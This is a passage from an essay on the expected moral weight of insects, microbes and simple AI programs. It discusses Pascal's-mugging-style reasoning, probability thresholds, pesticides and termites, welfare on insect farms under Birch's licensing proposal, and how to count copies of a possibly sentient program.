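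Defenders of aggregation have a good reply. It seems right to cause one person an hour of agony if that spares a hundred people an hour of slightly milder pain. But we could repeat that comparison, making the pain a little milder each time, until we concluded that it was right to cause one person an hour of agony to spare a vast number of people a headache. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the steps, and none of the steps looks unreasonable on its own. We could instead deny that human and insect welfare are comparable, but then we couldn't say that agony in a billion ants was worse than a scratch on one person's finger.

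Tiny probabilities raise a separate problem, which Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging". In Sebo's example, a mugger asks for your money and promises to return with more. You don't believe it, so the mugger keeps raising the sum. If the sums grow faster than your confidence shrinks, handing over the money will eventually have the higher expected value. Sebo calls the same problem with very small creatures "Pascal's bugging". Microbes are so numerous that they might dominate the calculation even if each has only an astronomically small chance of feeling an astronomically small amount.

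We could avoid this by ignoring any probability below some threshold. The usual objection is that thresholds let people ignore serious risks by dividing them up. A factory that exposes each of ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death will probably kill several of them. But those risks are largely independent, while our uncertainty about microbes is mostly about whether microbes in general feel anything. If one bacterium feels nothing, the others almost certainly feel nothing either, so helping a trillion of them is hardly more likely to do any good than helping one. If we apply the threshold to the combined probability of doing any good, we can ignore the bacteria and still take the factory's risk seriously.

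Insects would be much harder to ignore on these grounds, because a 1% chance isn't tiny. People routinely insure their homes against less likely disasters.

People who accept the numbers may still worry about making things worse. *Caring about bugs isn't weird* prompted a discussion of whether doing good "in expectation" is enough when an organisation can easily hurt the animals it means to help. One reply was that this worry would also count against most efforts to help farmed chickens and pigs, since those efforts change land use and so affect far more wild invertebrates.

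### Termites in the house and insects in the field

At the lower of the two illustrative weights, the homeowner can poison the termites without much hesitation, since the expected harm is small compared with losing a house. At the higher weight, it would be reasonable to pay a few hundred pounds more for a treatment that killed them faster. A homeowner who can't choose between the weights can still fix leaks and keep timber off the soil. These steps make sense at either weight because they can prevent an infestation, which is better for the homeowner and avoids the killing. Sebo recommends looking for policies like these that benefit both humans and other animals.

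Birch thinks an inclusive panel is unlikely to find a ban on pesticides or driving reasonably necessary, and he doesn't expect us to tolerate ants in our kitchens. A panel could still ask whether a less painful pesticide would protect the crop just as well.

The expected-weight approach gives a less clear answer about farmland. Spraying a field might kill billions of insects painfully, but it might also prevent the births of many more that would have died young. A utilitarian would need to know whether those lives would have been good or bad. A less painful poison that had the same effect on insect numbers would be better either way.

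### Insect farms

Farmers rear insects mostly to feed other animals, but also to feed people. Down To Earth estimates that 370 billion crickets are farmed each year. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Considerations for Farmed Black Soldier Flies* gives a figure of 200 to 300 billion for that species and describes animal welfare in the industry as completely unregulated. The European Union began approving new insect products for human consumption in 2021, but those approvals are not welfare rules. When Birch's book appeared, UK law recognised crabs and lobsters as sentient, but not insects.

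According to Rethink Priorities, the vast majority of farmed black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms never reach adulthood. For a rough estimate of the stakes, suppose farmers rear 250 billion fly larvae a year and each lives for three weeks. About 14 billion would be alive at any time. If we give them the median moral weight for silkworms, which are also larvae, their total expected weight equals that of about 29 million people. Using the mean instead gives about 260 million. These figures aren't evidence that the larvae suffer, but on the expected-weight approach they would justify spending a lot of money to find out.

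Birch proposes licensing insect farming companies rather than banning insect farms. Companies would have to follow a published code of good practice, and pay for research where there isn't enough evidence to write one. The requirement would cover investigation priorities as well as candidates, so a company couldn't avoid it by farming only larvae. He also thinks it would be proportionate to ban slaughter methods that needlessly prolong the suffering of candidates, such as boiling them alive without stunning. Killing larvae at a younger age, when they may be less likely to be sentient, might not help, because farmers would need more of them to produce the same amount of protein.

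Browning and Veit argue that now may be a key time to act, while the insect farming industry is still writing its guidelines. Chickens are an example of what can happen otherwise. *Challenges in farmed insect welfare beyond the question of sentience* notes that intense selection increased the growth rate of meat chickens by more than 300% and caused painful skeletal disorders. Researchers have already genetically modified black soldier fly larvae to grow much larger.

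Birch's licences seem worthwhile even to someone who gives insects little moral weight, since they would mainly cost money and could prevent harm to hundreds of billions of animals. Sebo's principles could eventually require much more, such as giving up insect farming if we learned that it causes great suffering and that other feed does less harm.

### Programs that anyone can copy

Sebo told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that there could one day be more AI systems than insects. Most of them might be very simple. If the learning agent at the hot plate has a one-in-a-million chance of sentience and, if sentient, one-millionth of a person's moral weight, its expected weight is 10^-12 of a person's. A single copy therefore seems safe to ignore. But the agent might need only a hundred bytes of memory, so a company with 100 petabytes to spare could store 10^15 copies. Running them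 all at once would give them a combined expected weight of 1,000 people.

Termites need time and wood to multiply, but a programmer can make many copies of a simple agent with one command. If contented programs also count morally, a company could claim to make up for the suffering on its insect farm by running enough of them overnight. Hardly anyone would accept this, which is a reason to doubt that we should multiply small, guessed moral weights by numbers that people can choose.

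If a thousand computers run the same program with the same inputs, there may be only one experience, repeated in different places, and perhaps the copies shouldn't count separately. But we would surely say that two people with exactly the same toothache had two pains. Counting the copies as one would also mean that adding a little random noise to each copy's surroundings turns one subject into a thousand, and it's strange that noise should make such a moral difference.

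Like the bacteria, the copies also share one source of uncertainty. If the program feels nothing, none of its 10^15 copies feel anything. Someone who ignores one-in-a-million chances of this kind can therefore ignore all the copies and still take precautions for insects.

Birch would probably not count the hot-plate agent as a candidate. For AI, he recommends looking for signs that a system has developed features that are important in theories of consciousness, such as a global workspace. This test excludes most simple programs, but researchers would have to say how rich a workspace must be, since even the five-unit network has a crude one. Birch also points out that a simulated animal brain could be sentient without being very intelligent, so a company planning to run a million simulated fly brains might need a licence sooner than a company with a better chess program.

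A code of good practice for such programs would be difficult to write. A farmer can give larvae more space, but a programmer who makes all of an agent's rewards positive may not change how it works. The programmer can at least avoid running more copies than the work requires.
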